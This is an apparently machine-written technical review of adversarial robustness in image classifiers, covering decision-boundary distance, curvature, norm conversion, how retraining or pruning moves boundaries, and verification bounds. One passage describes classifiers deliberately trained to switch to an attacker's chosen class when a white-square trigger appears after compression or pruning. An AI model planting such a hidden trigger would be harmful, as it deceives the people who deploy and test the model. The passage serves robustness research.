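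Evidence on how well the plain estimate works is mixed. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) tested a Euclidean version on ReLU networks with ten inputs, at 200 test points where two classifiers disagreed. The estimate was typically accurate, and it improved as the networks grew from 938 to 6.4 million parameters. But these points lay between two decision boundaries, so the distances were short, and a linear approximation tends to be more accurate over short distances. *The Missing Margin* (2023) cites a study in which a linear approximation probably gave a value well below the true distance.

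### A large margin with a nearby boundary

A large logit margin does not imply a large boundary distance, because the estimated distance is the margin divided by the gradient norm. A sample with a margin of 5 and a gradient norm of 500 has an estimated distance of 0.01, while one with a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 10 has an estimated distance of 0.1.

Within one model, though, the logit margin and the distance to the boundary may rank samples in nearly the same order. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if the two orders are identical. They proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates safe samples from vulnerable ones. They then estimated ℓ∞ boundary distances for 10,000 test images on a range of robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models.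 The rank correlation was strong for most of the models, up to 0.86, where 1 means identical order.

Two CIFAR-10 models, both trained with methods designed to increase the boundary distance directly, had a much weaker correlation. One of them used the method of Xu and colleagues. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that limiting how fast a network's scores can change does not guarantee consistency either, because the scores may still change much more slowly around one sample than around another.

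The more serious problem for model updates is that the threshold is specific to one model, because a new model's scores may be on a different scale.

### What a search can find

Researchers improve on a single linear estimate by searching for a point on the other side of the boundary. DeepFool, a widely used attack, approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. The measured distance is the size of the total change to the input.

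That number is an upper bound, because there may be a nearer boundary crossing in a direction the search did not try. Methods that use less compute can greatly overestimate the distance. *The Missing Margin* lists one that averages the distance to the boundary in five random directions, and another that searches along the line between two samples of different classes. Fawzi and colleagues' result implies that a nearly flat boundary is typically about $\sqrt d$ times as far away in a random direction as in the nearest direction, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

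These distances are upper bounds, so a distance greater than ε does not prove that a sample is safe. Ngnawé and colleagues checked their distances against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. For CIFAR-10, the two estimates of the share of samples that were safe at 8/255 differed by 1.3 percentage points on average. This agreement supports the estimates, but both methods could still miss the same adversarial examples.

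### Fifty directions around each image

The nearest point on the boundary gives little information about the rest of it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped more of the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, with a naturally trained version (trained on unaltered images) and an adversarially trained version of each.

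For each image, Paiton and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the shortest change that caused a misclassification while keeping every pixel valid. They repeated the search for up to 50 directions, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. They also located the boundary between these directions, using bisection along 100 random combinations of the directions found so far. They measured all distances in the ℓ2 norm.

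Their accuracy figures at different distances give the number of images, out of 100, for which a given direction reached a wrong class:

| Direction and ℓ2 distance | Naturally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| First direction, within 0.25 | 98 | 12 |
| Tenth direction, within 0.25 | 89 | 0 |
| First direction, within 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Tenth direction, within 1 | 100 | 19 |

The naturally trained network's decision boundary is close to the input in many independent directions, and adversarial training moves it farther away. The measurements show this increase, although the paper's abstract could be read as saying that adversarial training reduces the distances. Between the 50 directions, the distance mostly grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, but for some images the boundary was much farther away in places. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence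 against the early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. An update that blocks an attacker's best direction may therefore leave dozens of others that work almost as well.

The averages over random combinations leave out boundary points with impossible pixel values, which removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for the naturally trained network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. If the discarded points tended to be the distant ones, the averages understate the distance to the boundary in a typical direction. The problem was worse on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white already. In six-dimensional subspaces around these images, the naturally trained network's boundary lay outside the valid pixel range 90% of the time.

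### How much the boundary curves

The linear formula would be reliable if the boundary were flat, and there was indirect evidence of flatness before anyone measured it fully. Fawzi and colleagues defined curvature as one over the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side. They had a rule that limiting an attacker to $m$ random directions increases the distance to the boundary by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, and they proved that it holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. On four image networks, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even with only 1% of the directions. Two-dimensional slices of the boundary looked nearly flat except where the regions of three classes met. However, an attacker would not choose directions at random.

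Paiton and colleagues measured curvature with the *shape operator*. An arrow perpendicular to the boundary tilts as it moves along a curved part, but not along a flat one. The shape operator is the matrix that converts a small step along the boundary into this tilt, up to a sign. Its eigenvalues, the principal curvatures, measure how much the boundary bends in the directions where it bends most and least. On a sphere of radius $r$ they all equal $1/r$. Computing them requires second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at the edges of their linear regions, so Paiton and colleagues trained versions with a smooth function in place of the ReLU. They used 50 of the images and ten directions for each.

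At every boundary point examined, the surface curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved near adversarial examples than between two test images, and more curved within the subspaces found by the attack than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary both near adversarial examples and between test images. The linear estimate should therefore be more reliable for an adversarially trained network, and least reliable for a naturally trained network in the directions an attack would use.

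Even slight curvature can matter across a whole box. At a distance $t$ along a boundary with curvature $\kappa$, the surface is about $\kappa t^2/2$ from its tangent plane. A corner of the CIFAR-10 box is 1.74 from the centre in Euclidean distance, so with a curvature of 0.1, treating the boundary as flat gives an error of about 0.15 over that distance. This is large compared with the distance from the centre to the boundary, which is often less than 0.25.

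Paiton and colleagues also tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres and criticised them. One formula, as printed, leaves out a normalisation and gives errors of many orders of magnitude. Their criticism of another, from Poole and colleagues, is too harsh. The errors they report for it are exactly those produced by adding a single zero, for the direction at right angles to the surface, to a list of otherwise correct curvatures. In 3,072 dimensions, that zero would hardly affect the average.

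Boundary distance differed much more between natural and adversarial training than between architectures. The two naturally trained networks had similar distances despite their different architectures. The adversarially trained WideResNet had larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet, which Paiton and colleagues attribute more to differences in training settings than to architecture. The curvature comparison is weaker evidence because it covers only ten images for the larger network.

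An update that keeps the training method and changes the architecture might thus leave the *average* distance about the same. Individual images could still become safe or vulnerable, and the study provides little evidence about them. It used one random seed for each CIFAR-10 network. For MNIST, it compared five seeds and found that distances varied less between seeds for one image than between images for one seed.

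### Converting between norms

Euclidean measurements like these do not directly show whether the boundary enters an ε-box. A change of Euclidean length 0.25 alters each input by only 0.0045 if it is spread evenly over 3,072 inputs, but it would be far outside the box if it were concentrated in one.

In the concentric-spheres example of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, the boundary that is equally far from both classes depends on the norm. Let the radii be 1 and 2. The Euclidean version is then the sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 from each class. To find a point of the ℓ∞ version, rest a cube on top of the inner sphere and let it grow until its upper corners touch the outer one. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both classes. Half the side of the cube, $\Delta$, satisfies

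$$(d-1)\Delta^2 + (1 + 2\Delta)^2 = 4.$$

In two dimensions, $\Delta$ is 0.47. In 3,072 dimensions it is 0.031, because a corner's many sideways coordinates add up to a long distance even when each is small. The centre lies directly above the top of the inner sphere, so its Euclidean distance from that class is also 0.031, compared with 0.5 for the halfway sphere.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell correctly conclude that no single boundary is best for every norm, but the example of the spheres does not prove this if "best" means keeping the largest minimum distance from the samples. Any boundary between the spheres comes within $0.5/\sqrt d$ of some sample in the ℓ∞ norm. The halfway sphere comes no closer than that, so it is optimal in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

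Two samples are enough to show that a single boundary cannot always be as far as possible from the data in both Euclidean and ℓ∞ distance. One class has a sample at (0, 0) and the other has one at (1, 0.4). A boundary can stay up to 0.539 away from both samples in Euclidean distance, or up to 0.5 away in ℓ∞ distance. A boundary that did both would have to put the point (0.51, 0) in both classes, because that point is less than 0.539 from the first sample in Euclidean distance and less than 0.5 from the second in ℓ∞ distance.

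Trained models show similar differences. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests in which a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks fell to 35% accuracy under Euclidean attacks. They also cite another model that scored 80% under Euclidean attacks but 8% under ℓ∞ attacks.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, argue that the choice of norm often makes little difference to measurement. They wanted to estimate the size of the boundary from the share of random points that lie close to it. Their theory uses Euclidean distance, but the fast gradient sign method, an ℓ∞ attack, was quicker to run. They proved that for a flat boundary in a random direction, the ratio between the ℓ∞ and Euclidean distances is almost constant, so the ℓ∞ distance can replace the Euclidean one when only relative sizes matter.

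Their theorem as printed is missing a factor of $\sqrt d$, but their conclusion still holds. The printed ratio approaches $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$, which is impossible because Euclidean distance is never smaller than ℓ∞ distance. The correct ratio is about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, or 44 for CIFAR-10, and the same correction to their variance bound gives a standard deviation of at most about 1.1.

The conversion between Euclidean and ℓ∞ distance depends on the boundary being nearly flat and facing in a random direction. For a flat boundary, the ratio of Euclidean to ℓ∞ distance is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which is 10 instead of 44 if only 100 inputs matter and they matter equally. An update that makes a network rely on fewer pixels would change this ratio, and could make the ℓ∞ distance grow while the Euclidean distance shrinks. The conversion is reasonable for comparing averages over similar networks,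 but not for deciding whether one sample has stayed safe.

### The boundary during ordinary training

Each pass through the training data, or epoch, changes the model slightly. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) used DeepFool after every epoch to track the average distance to the decision boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Its main example was a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes.

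Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. It fell by about the same amount for training and test images, and by less for a network trained on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 results announced in the paper were left for a later version.

Accuracy would not have revealed the falling distance, because it was improving for much of the same period. Mickisch and colleagues argue that overfitting is therefore an unlikely cause. Insufficient capacity is also unlikely, because the same architecture behaved differently when they replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples. The distance then stayed fairly high on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on MNIST, where the average Euclidean distance was nearly twice that of ordinary training. The adversarial examples came from an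 ℓ∞ attack, so in this case training against ℓ∞ perturbations also helped in the Euclidean norm.

Part of the fall comes from newly corrected images. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and training pushes the boundary towards them. When the boundary passes one, that image joins the correctly classified group with a distance near zero and lowers the group's average. Mickisch and colleagues judged from the distributions that this did not explain the whole fall.

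The result suggests that further training on the same data can bring the boundary into the boxes of samples that were safe before, but the averages do not show how many samples this affects. A falling upper bound also does not prove that the true distance fell, because DeepFool may have found shorter routes to the boundary as the network changed. When DeepFool failed on an image, Mickisch and colleagues added random noise and tried again, which could make the measured distance too long, perhaps more often at some epochs than at others. They suggest checking the distances with stronger attacks, or with formal verification, which would supply lower bounds.

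## Theory of how a change in the model moves the boundary

When the average distance to the boundary falls during training, only some of the safe samples become vulnerable. Whether a particular sample can become vulnerable depends on its old worst-case margin and on how much the model's scores change over its ε-box.

### A guarantee from the scores

Write $z_k$ for the old model's score for class $k$ and $z'_k$ for the new model's. Suppose that no score changes by more than τ anywhere in the box:

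$$|z'_k(x+\delta) - z_k(x+\delta)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } x+\delta \in B_\varepsilon(x).$$

At each point, the true class's score then falls by at most τ. Every rival's score rises by at most τ, so the highest rival score does too. The logit margin is the difference between the two, so it falls by at most 2τ:

$$m'(x+\delta) \ge m(x+\delta) - 2\tau \ge M - 2\tau,$$

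where $M$ is the old worst-case margin. This holds at every point of the box, including the one where the new margin is smallest, so $M' \ge M - 2\tau$. The same argument with the two models exchanged gives $M' \le M + 2\tau$.

A sample with $M > 2\tau$ therefore stays safe, and one with $M \le -2\tau$ stays unsafe. Between these values, the sample may be safe or unsafe after the update. If $M = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the new worst-case margin is at least 0.1. If $\tau = 0.3$, the true class's score can fall by 0.3 while the best rival's rises by 0.3 at the old worst point, which lowers the margin to −0.1, so the factor of 2 is necessary.

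Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, proved this result for a network and a pruned copy with some weights set to zero. They wanted to check the pruned copy and apply the answer to the original, but the proof works for any two models with the same classes.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because τ can increase without the boundary moving. Adding 5 to every score makes τ equal to 5, and rescaling the scores can also raise it. We can avoid the effect of an added constant by bounding the drop in the logit margin instead of the change in each score. For a linear classifier, the largest such drop is the quantity $D + \varepsilon\|\Delta w\|_1$ from the exact theory. We can correct for a change of scale by rescaling the new model's scores before comparing them with the old model's.

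### Why agreement on known inputs is not enough

It is easy to measure how much the scores change at the sample itself, or at every image in a test set. Neither measurement limits τ over the box. Take ε = 8/255 and a point $c$ in the box at ℓ∞ distance 6/255 from the sample, and let the new model lower the true class's score so that the margin at any input $u$ becomes

$$m'(u) = m(u) - 2\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\|u-c\|_\infty}{2/255}\right).$$

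The two models agree exactly except in a small cube around $c$. At $c$ the margin drops by 2, so $c$ becomes an adversarial example if its old margin was below 2. The new scores are still continuous, and if a ReLU network can produce the old scores, one can also produce the new scores exactly. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cube takes up $4^{-3072}$ of the volume of the unclipped box, so test images and random noisy copies of them would be unlikely to fall inside it.

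Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, describe the same possibility in another setting. They study whether advice such as "earn 10,000 more and the model will approve your loan" remains valid after the lender updates the model. They call an update *targeted* if someone designs it to invalidate one particular piece of advice, which distinguishes it from ordinary retraining. They prove that a model quite similar to the old one can always invalidate the advice. The dent shows only that agreement on test data does not prove a safe sample will stay safe. Experiments are needed to measure how often retraining produces something like it.

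A network can be deliberately trained so that a later change to its weights greatly alters its predictions on some inputs but barely affects its test accuracy. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) trained image classifiers to behave normally until someone compressed them by replacing the last layer's weight matrix with a lower-rank approximation, which takes less storage. For one CIFAR-10 network, reducing the rank from 10 to 8 lowered the accuracy on ordinary images from 85.9% to 85.1%. But among images with a white square in the corner, the share that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class rose from 10.1% to 96.2%. A white square changes a few pixels by a lot, so these images usually lie outside the ε-box. The experiment supports the general point that test accuracy can miss a large change in a network, but it doesn't measure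 how often compression makes a safe sample vulnerable.

To get from agreement at one point to agreement over a box, we need a limit on how fast the difference between the models can vary. If each score's difference changes by at most $K$ per unit of ℓ∞ distance and is at most $\tau_0$ at the sample, then

$$\tau \le \tau_0 + K\varepsilon.$$

In the dent example, $\tau_0$ is zero, and $K$ is 255 because the margin falls by 2 over a distance of 2/255. The bound is therefore $255 \times 8/255 = 8$, four times the true τ of 2.

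### Computing τ over a box

A program that verifies neural networks can bound the range of a network's output over a box. *ReluDiff* (2020) explains why comparing two networks' ranges is a poor way to bound the difference between their outputs. In one of its examples, the two inputs range from 4 to 6 and from 1 to 5. The bounds put one network's output between −12.7 and 14.1 and the other's between −11 and 15, so the comparison allows a difference of almost 28. This method could not show that even two identical networks agree, because it ignores that both receive the same input.

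*Differential verification* avoids this by following the difference between the two networks through their layers. This is exact only while each ReLU unit stays on one of its two linear pieces throughout the box. Where a unit may switch, the method must use an approximation wide enough to be safe. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, developed the idea for networks that engineers prune and retrain before deployment. They also proposed a confidence-based form of equivalence that they can prove for large parts of the input space, not just near chosen inputs.

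Li and colleagues give a simpler formula, which can be much looser. Let $W_l$ and $W'_l$ be the old and new weights of layer $l$, out of $L$ layers, and let $\Delta W_l$ be their difference. Write $\|W\|$ for the largest ℓ1 norm of any row of a matrix, and let $H_{l-1}$ be an upper limit on the size of the values that enter layer $l$ of the old network while the input stays in the box. If the biases (the constants added in each layer) stay the same, then

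$$\tau \le \sum_{l=1}^{L} \|\Delta W_l\|\, H_{l-1} \prod_{j=l+1}^{L} \|W'_j\|.$$

Each term follows the change made in one layer. The change can alter that layer's values by at most $\|\Delta W_l\| H_{l-1}$, and each later layer can enlarge this by at most the norm of its weights. (The activation function between layers must not enlarge differences, and the ReLU does not.)

In a one-hidden-layer network that takes CIFAR-10 images, an update might change every first-layer weight by 0.001 and leave the second layer, whose norm is 10, unchanged. Pixel values are at most 1, so the formula gives $\tau \le 3072 \times 0.001 \times 10 = 30.7$, and only a sample with a worst-case margin above 61 would certainly stay safe. If the signs of the changes were random, the input to a typical hidden unit for a mid-grey image would change by only about 0.03, roughly a hundredth of the 3.07 that the formula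 allows. A low value of τ from this formula proves that samples with large enough margins stay safe, but a high value may only mean that the bound is loose.

### Bounds from the size of the weight change

Put all the weights of a network into one long vector θ and write $\Delta\theta$ for its change. At a fixed input, suppose the ℓp norm of the change in the scores is at most $L_\theta$ times the ℓp norm of the change in the weights. This number $L_\theta$ is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast one quantity can change with another. Evans and Tanner prove that an update can make the model misclassify a correctly classified input only if

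$$m(x) \le 2^{(p-1)/p}\, L_\theta\, \|\Delta\theta\|_p.$$

A rival overtakes the true class only if the drop $a$ in the true class's score and the rise $b$ in the rival's score add up to at least the margin, so $a + b \ge m(x)$. These are two of the changes in the scores, so $(|a|^p + |b|^p)^{1/p}$ is at most $L_\theta\|\Delta\theta\|_p$. For a fixed value of that norm, $a + b$ is largest when $a$ and $b$ are equal, and it is then $2^{(p-1)/p}$ times the norm. This factor is 1 for $p = 1$, about 1.41 for $p = 2$ and 2 for $p = \infty$. For $p = \infty$, the bound is again 2τ, with $\tau = L_\theta\|\Delta\theta\|_\infty$.

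If only the last layer changes, this bound can be exact. The scores are then the last layer's weights times the feature vector that the earlier layers compute, and for $p = 2$ the constant $L_\theta$ is the length of that vector. If the vector has length 10 and the margin is 2, no change shorter than $2/(\sqrt 2 \times 10) \approx 0.14$ can cause an error. A change of exactly that length produces a tie if it subtracts a multiple of the feature vector from the true class's weights and adds the same multiple to the rival's.

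In deeper networks the bound can be very loose. Evans and Tanner pruned a ResNet-18, a common image network, that they had trained to start misbehaving after pruning. They followed one input with a margin of 2.55:

| Weights set to zero | Largest loss of margin the bound allows | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

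At 10% the bound rules out an error, and none occurred. The first error came at 17%, when the bound was more than 28 times the original margin. Evans and Tanner describe the safe range as provable under their assumptions, but they estimated $L_\theta$ from the slope of the scores at the network's current weights. The scores may change faster somewhere between the old weights and the new ones, so the estimate isn't a certificate.

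The size of the change needed also depends on which layer changes. For a small five-layer network, Evans and Tanner calculated the smallest change to a single layer that would produce a particular set of barely wrong scores. Its length was 0.421 for the first layer and 0.104 for the fourth. Allowing several layers to change at once can only reduce the total length required.

Earlier work limited the change in each weight separately, which suits an update that rounds weights to save memory. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, let every weight in a layer change by at most η. In the last layer, this can lower the margin by up to 2η times the ℓ1 norm of the features. With 512 features that average 0.5 in magnitude and η = 0.01, the margin can fall by up to 5.12. For a change in an earlier layer,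 their bound also includes norms of all the later layers as factors. Evans and Tanner call these bounds far less precise than their own exact results because the bounds combine the worst case of every layer.

All these results concern one input. The extension to a box is a short derivation. Let $L_{\text{box}}$ be a value of $L_\theta$ that is valid at every point of the box. If

$$M > 2^{(p-1)/p}\, L_{\text{box}}\, \|\Delta\theta\|_p,$$

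then the old margin at every point of the box is larger than the right-hand side. By Evans and Tanner's result, the update creates no error at any of these points, and the sample stays safe. The constant has to be valid over the whole box because a change can cancel out at the sample and not elsewhere. For example, a change to the last layer has no effect on the sample's scores if its rows are at right angles to the sample's features, but other points in the box have different features.

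Even for a linear classifier, where we can calculate $L_{\text{box}}$ exactly, this condition can be far too strict. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, every weight grew in magnitude by 0.01 and the worst score fell by 0.96. If the image is mid-grey and the classifier has as many positive weights as negative ones, the constant $b$ can stay the same. The weight change then has Euclidean length 0.55 and the longest input in the box has length 29.5, so the bound allows a fall of about 16. (The factor of $\sqrt 2$ is not needed because the single score is already the margin.) The bound is this large because it also covers a weight change in the same direction as the image, although such a change would mostly alter the image's own score.

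### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

Bounds based on the weight change are of little use for a model retrained from scratch, because two networks can compute exactly the same function with very different weights. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 1, and another has −5 and 2. Swapping the two units moves the weight vector a Euclidean distance of about 14.2 but changes no output. In a ReLU network, we can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the function. A new random seed may put similar units in a different order and at different scales, so $\|\Delta\theta\|$ may be huge while τ is small. If the new model has a different architecture, τ is still defined but $\Delta\theta$ is not.

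The reverse also happens. In the pruning experiment, a weight change of Euclidean length 0.09 took the margin from 2.55 to −2.83.

Hamman and colleagues therefore describe an update by its outputs. Their definition of a *naturally occurring* model change allows the weights to change by any amount. It treats the new model's output at each input as random, with the old output as its average, and sets a common limit on how fast the outputs can change from one input to the next. The variance of the new output must be at most a small number ν for realistic inputs but may be larger for others. So the expected absolute difference between the old and new outputs, averaged over realistic inputs, is at most $\sqrt\nu$. If ν is 0.0004, for instance, the two models' probabilities differ by at most 0.02 on average.

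This is a more plausible picture of retraining than a small step in weight space, but it does not bound τ. Many points in an ε-box are unlike any real image, and the definition permits a larger variance at those points. Hamman and colleagues derive guarantees that hold with high probability for a given point, but an attacker chooses the worst point in the box after seeing the new model. The assumption about the average is also strong, because the new outputs may shift systematically in one direction if the owner retrains on data from a changed population.

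### The speed of the boundary

When training changes the weights gradually, we can calculate how fast the boundary approaches a sample. Xu and colleagues treat the weights as a smooth function of time, $\theta(t)$. Let $R(t)$ be the sample's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary and $\hat x(t)$ the nearest boundary point in that norm. The logit margin at that point is $m(\hat x, \theta)$, and $g$ is its gradient with respect to the input.

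As at the worst corner for a linear classifier, each input that affects the margin at $\hat x$ has moved by the full distance $R$, against the sign of its gradient. If an input has moved by less than $R$, its gradient must be zero, since otherwise the attacker could use the remaining room to cross the boundary with a smaller change. So when $R$ grows at the rate $R'$, each input with a nonzero gradient moves at the rate $-\mathrm{sign}(g_i)R'$, and

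$$g \cdot \hat x' = -\|g\|_1 R'.$$

The point also stays on the boundary as the weights change, so its margin remains zero. Differentiating $m(\hat x(t), \theta(t)) = 0$ gives

$$g \cdot \hat x' + \nabla_\theta m \cdot \theta' = 0.$$

Combining the two equations gives the speed of the boundary relative to the sample:

$$R' = \frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x, \theta) \cdot \theta'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the rate at which the weight change raises the margin at the current boundary point. If it is positive, that point becomes correctly classified and the boundary moves away from the sample, while a negative value brings the boundary closer. For a linear classifier, the formula is the derivative of $s(x)/\|w\|_1$. Xu and colleagues leave out clipping. With clipping, pixels that have reached black or white drop out of the sum $\|g\|_1$, so the same change in the margin moves the boundary farther.

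Suppose a sample's boundary distance is 10/255 and the gradient norm at the nearest boundary point is 50. With ε = 8/255 the sample is safe, provided this really is the nearest point. If the margin is nearly linear between the sample and the boundary, the sample's own margin is about $50 \times 10/255 \approx 1.96$, but the worst-case margin in the box is only $50 \times 2/255 \approx 0.39$. Now let an update lower the margin at the boundary point by 0.5. The distance falls by

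$$\frac{0.5}{50} = 0.01 = \frac{2.55}{255},$$

to about 7.45/255, and the boundary is inside the box. If the margin fell by the same 0.5 everywhere, the sample's own margin would still be 1.46, which looks comfortable in an ordinary test. The worst-case margin would be about −0.11.

### One step of adversarial training

Xu and colleagues tested whether a training step meant to push the boundary away from a batch of samples does so for all of them. They used two partly trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The first, trained on unaltered images, had an accuracy of 85% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The second, trained adversarially, had an accuracy of 75% on unaltered images and 42% under attack. They ran a single step of adversarial training with ε = 8/255 on each model and calculated the boundary's speed for the correctly classified images in the same batch.

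Among images with a boundary distance below 8/255, the speed was negative for 28.8% with the first model and 29.4% with the second. The boundary was moving towards these images even though the step had been computed on them. Every image below this distance was already vulnerable, so these percentages do not measure how many safe samples a step makes unsafe. The first model had practically no safe samples that a step could make unsafe.

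Retraining can move the boundary closer to some samples because all the samples share the same weights. Take a classifier with a single input and a threshold at 0.50, and let ε be 0.04. Three samples of the upper class are at 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and one of the lower class is at 0.48. All four are vulnerable because they are within ε of the threshold. Lowering the threshold would reduce the loss on the three upper samples, while raising it would reduce the loss on the lower one, so a step that reduces the average loss may lower the threshold to 0.495. The upper samples are then each 0.005 farther from the threshold, but the lower sample's distance shrinks from 0.020 to 0.015.

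In a network, a gradient step of size η on $n$ samples changes the margin at sample $i$'s nearest boundary point by about

$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \ell_j \cdot \nabla_\theta m(\hat x_i, \theta),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the training loss for sample $j$. The sample's own term will often be positive, but the terms from the other samples can outweigh it. Even its own term may be negative, because adversarial training calculates the loss at the worst point that an attack found in the full box, and this may be some way past the boundary point $\hat x_i$.

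Xu and colleagues also tracked the speeds throughout a run of adversarial training. They left out the first ten epochs because the model classified too few images correctly. After that, the share of vulnerable training images with negative speed declined but never reached zero. They later used the speed formula to design a training method that prioritizes the smallest distances.

The speeds depend on a search for the nearest boundary point. Xu and colleagues kept only points that approximately satisfied the conditions for a nearest point. This excluded about 15% of the correctly classified images, which may have behaved differently. The search also accepted points with a margin of up to 0.1 in either direction, which corresponds to a distance error of about 0.5/255 if the gradient norm is 50.

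### Large updates, jumps and new pockets

The speed formula is exact for an infinitely small step, but over a larger step the gradient can change as the boundary moves. In the worked example, suppose the gradient norm is 50 only within 1/255 of the boundary and 10 closer to the sample. The sample's margin is then about 0.55. If the margin drops by 0.5 everywhere, the boundary comes to within about 1.25/255 of the sample, while the formula gives 7.45/255.

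A different part of the boundary can also become the nearest. Suppose one part is 10/255 away and another is 12/255 away in a different direction. If an update moves the first part out by 1/255 and the second in by 5/255, the boundary distance falls to 7/255, even though the speed at the original nearest point was positive. This can realistically happen in naturally trained networks, which often have a boundary close to an image in dozens of independent directions. Xu and colleagues note that their formula remains valid for a point that is nearest only among its neighbours, but it then gives the speed of that part of the boundary alone.

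An update can make parts of the boundary appear or disappear. If the margin has a local minimum of 0.1 inside the box, an update that lowers it there by 0.2 creates a new pocket of errors, even if the old boundary doesn't move. The speed at the old boundary point therefore doesn't predict new pockets. When the margin near the minimum has the form $-c + kr^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the minimum, the pocket's radius is $\sqrt{c/k}$. The radius grows infinitely fast when $c$ passes zero, because the margin's gradient at the pocket's edge is zero at that moment.

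Retraining from scratch does not follow a path from the old weights to the new ones, but the derivation can use a path between the outputs instead. Mix the two models' margins as $(1-t)m + tm'$ and let $t$ go from 0 to 1. At the old boundary point $m(\hat x)$ is zero, so the margin there starts to change at the rate $m'(\hat x)$. The first estimate of the change in distance is therefore

$$\frac{m'(\hat x)}{\|g\|_1},$$

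where $g$ is the old model's gradient at $\hat x$. This requires only one evaluation of the new model and works for any architecture. The size of the estimate is unreliable when the models differ a lot, but a negative sign is conclusive. If the new model classifies the sample correctly and misclassifies $\hat x$, its boundary crosses the segment between them, so it is closer to the sample than the old one was. A positive sign means only that the boundary has moved back at that point, and the new model may still misclassify other points in the box.

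## Proofs of safety and how they vary with the random seed

A verifier is a program that calculates a lower bound on the logit margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the calculation is a certificate that the model makes no errors in the box.

### Bounding the margin

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, follows ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If the inputs to a unit range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the unit's weighted sum cannot fall below

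$$\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i + b.$$

Swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the upper limit. A ReLU replaces any negative end of the range with zero, which gives an input range for the next layer. Li and colleagues use these ranges to shrink a verification problem before solving it exactly.

For a single linear layer, this is the worst-corner calculation and it is exact. With more layers it can be loose, because it assumes that every unit can reach its own worst value at the same time. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

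$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 - 0.1),$$

and let the logit margin be $m = 0.12 - h_1 + 2h_2$. The sample is at (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, so $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The intervals are 0 to 0.2 for $h_1$ and 0 to 0.1 for $h_2$, which gives

$$m \ge 0.12 - 0.2 + 2 \times 0 = -0.08.$$

The sample is safe, but the verifier has failed to prove it. The bound combines $h_1 = 0.2$ with $h_2 = 0$, which no single input can produce, because the first requires $x_1 - x_2 = 0.2$ and the second requires $x_1 - x_2$ to be at most 0.1. The true minimum is 0.02, reached for example at (0.55, 0.45).

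Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve how each unit depends on the input. When a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, its output is at least 0, at least $z$, and at most $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. These three limits form a triangle. In the example, $h_1$ is therefore at most $0.5(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2)$. The smallest margin within these limits is −0.03, at $x_1 - x_2 = 0.1$ with $h_1 = 0.15$, which is closer to the true minimum but still negative. The verifier can run the network at that point and find that $h_1$ is 0.1 and the margin is 0.02, so the apparent counterexample is spurious.

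### Splitting into cases

The verifier now splits the problem at the first ReLU. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1$ equals $x_1 - x_2$ exactly and the lower bound on the margin rises to 0.02. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1$ is zero and the margin is at least 0.12. The two cases cover the whole box and both lower bounds are positive, which completes the proof.

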